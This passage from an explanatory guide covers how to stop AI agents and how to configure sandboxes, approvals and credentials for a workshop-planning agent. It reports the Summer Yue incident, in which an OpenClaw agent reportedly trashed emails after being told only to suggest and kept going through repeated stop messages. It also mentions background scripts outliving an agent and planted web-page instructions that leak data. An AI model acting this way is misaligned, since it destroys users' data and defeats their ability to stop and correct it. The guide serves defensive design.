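When a user types "stop" during a run, the harness may only add the word to the context. This changes $c_t$, and therefore the probabilities of the next output, but the run continues unless the model complies. A stop button makes $P_t$ true, which ends the run regardless of what the model would have generated next.

The message may also arrive late. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* says that in the default mode, a new message doesn't interrupt a running tool, and if the model has issued several calls to run in parallel, all of them finish first. *Command queue* describes two other modes in which the message waits until the whole run is over. The documentation warns that asking the agent in ordinary language to stop "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". The command `/stop` goes to the harness instead of the model, and the harness reports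 whether the cancellation worked.

| Way of stopping | When it takes effect | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | At the next prediction, if the model complies | Everything, if it doesn't |
| Ending the harness's process | Almost at once | Background scripts, requests already sent, timers that start new runs |
| Revoking a credential | Usually at the next request that uses it | Local commands, and access through other credentials |

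Ending the harness's process is the surest way to prevent another prediction, but programs the harness started may keep running, like Ash's background scripts in *Agents of Chaos*. Revoking a credential takes effect at the service that accepts it, so it also blocks scripts and subagents that use the same credential, and the user can do it from another device. Neither method undoes what the agent has already done, and revoking one credential helps little if the agent has found another.

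Stopping an agent midway can itself cause damage. Suppose a user stops the workshop agent after it has emailed 17 of the 40 participants. The other 23 don't know their share, and a new run without a record of the first may email all 40, so 17 people get the message twice.

Developers can make stopping safer by having the agent work on a copy and replace the original only at the end, or by recording each item as it finishes. Databases offer transactions for this purpose, which apply either all of a group of changes or none of them. Without such precautions, a user who sees the agent doing something odd has to judge quickly whether stopping it partway would be worse than letting it finish. Stopping is clearly better when the agent is deleting something the user wants to keep.

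### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, couldn't stop her own AI agent by giving it instructions. She wrote on X that she had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it "speedrun" deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Fortune).

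Landymore describes Yue's screenshots in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action. It said it would trash everything from before February 15 that wasn't on her list of emails to keep. She replied "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. According to Tom's Hardware, she finally ended the relevant processes on the Mac mini.

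Yue's explanation is that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The experiments described earlier show that this can happen. But nobody has published the agent's full record, and Yue wasn't sure of the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and might have missed one.

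The account of the events also rests on her word and her screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the case as something the agent "reportedly" did, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that it never happened. The extent of the loss is uncertain too. Ahmed quotes a speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but in the screenshots the agent writes that it trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so some of these were probably recoverable.

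Outside sources support one part of the story. PC Gamer cites a reply telling Yue that "stop" on its own would have aborted the run, and notes that she never sent the word alone. In a version numbered for February 24, OpenClaw (2026) then added more phrases that its program treats as stop commands, including "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that", two of Yue's three messages. Before this change, the program probably passed both to the model as ordinary text.

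The instruction "Confirm before acting" was also only text in the context. If the harness had required approval for each deletion, compaction couldn't have removed that requirement. A mail credential that could read but not delete would have been even safer, since Yue had asked only for suggestions.

### One configuration for search, code and mail

Suppose the user organising the workshop for 40 people runs Codex on a laptop, with a mail tool from a Model Context Protocol server. The settings for Codex could be:

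```toml
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"
approval_policy = "on-request"
approvals_reviewer = "user"
web_search = "cached"

[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = false
```

The first line lets commands change files only in the project and temporary folders. The second and third send the user any request for more access, and the last keeps commands off the network. With cached search, the agent reads pages from OpenAI's stored index, so it can't leak data by requesting an attacker's web address, but the pages can still contain planted instructions.

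The sandbox doesn't cover the mail tool, so the mail server needs its own rules:

- It uses a credential that can send email but can't read or delete any.
- It refuses every address except the 40 participants'.
- It labels its sending tool "destructive", so that Codex always asks the user first. One call covers the whole batch, and the prompt shows the full text and the recipients.
- It waits ten minutes before sending and records each address as it goes, so that a new run can continue where a stopped one ended.

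Before starting, the user saves the project in Git. A small script ends the Codex process after 30 minutes, and the user can revoke the mail credential from a phone. Here is how the setup would handle several faults:

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| A command tries to delete the user's documents folder | The operating system refuses |
| A command deletes the budget file | The deletion succeeds, and the user restores the saved version |
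| The caterer's page asks for the guest list | The mail server refuses the caterer's address, and the shell has no network |
| The agent keeps repeating the same search | The script ends the process after 30 minutes |
| Planted text gets everyone's allergies into the email to participants | Only the user can stop it, by reading the prompt |
| The hall's page shows last year's price | The email probably goes out with the wrong share |

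With this configuration, the user normally answers one prompt, about an email that matters, instead of one for every command. But the user now has to add the caterer's address by hand before the agent can send a legitimate message there. Cached pages may also be older than live ones, so the agent is slightly more likely to get the wrong hall price.
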